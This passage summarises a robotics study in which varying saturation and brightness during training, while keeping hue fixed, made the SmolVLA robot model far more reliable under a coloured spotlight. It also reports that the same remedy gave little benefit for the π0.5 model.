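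Their remedy still varies saturation and brightness widely, and contrast and sharpness less, but leaves hue unchanged. With this training, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0% of trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight, where the original model succeeded in 21.3%. When training varied saturation and brightness over narrower ranges, the success rate under the spotlight was only 45.0%. The robot also distinguished red from pink, which have similar hues, in 82.5% of 40 trials under normal light, compared with 65.0% for the original model.

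It isn't obvious why training with fixed hues should protect against a coloured lamp, which changes the hues in the picture. The cameras' automatic white balance may have removed part of the colour cast. The remedy's effect also depends on the model. A second model, π0.5, often picked the wrong colour even without augmentation. Its success rate under normal light was 47.5% originally and 51.3% with the remedy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
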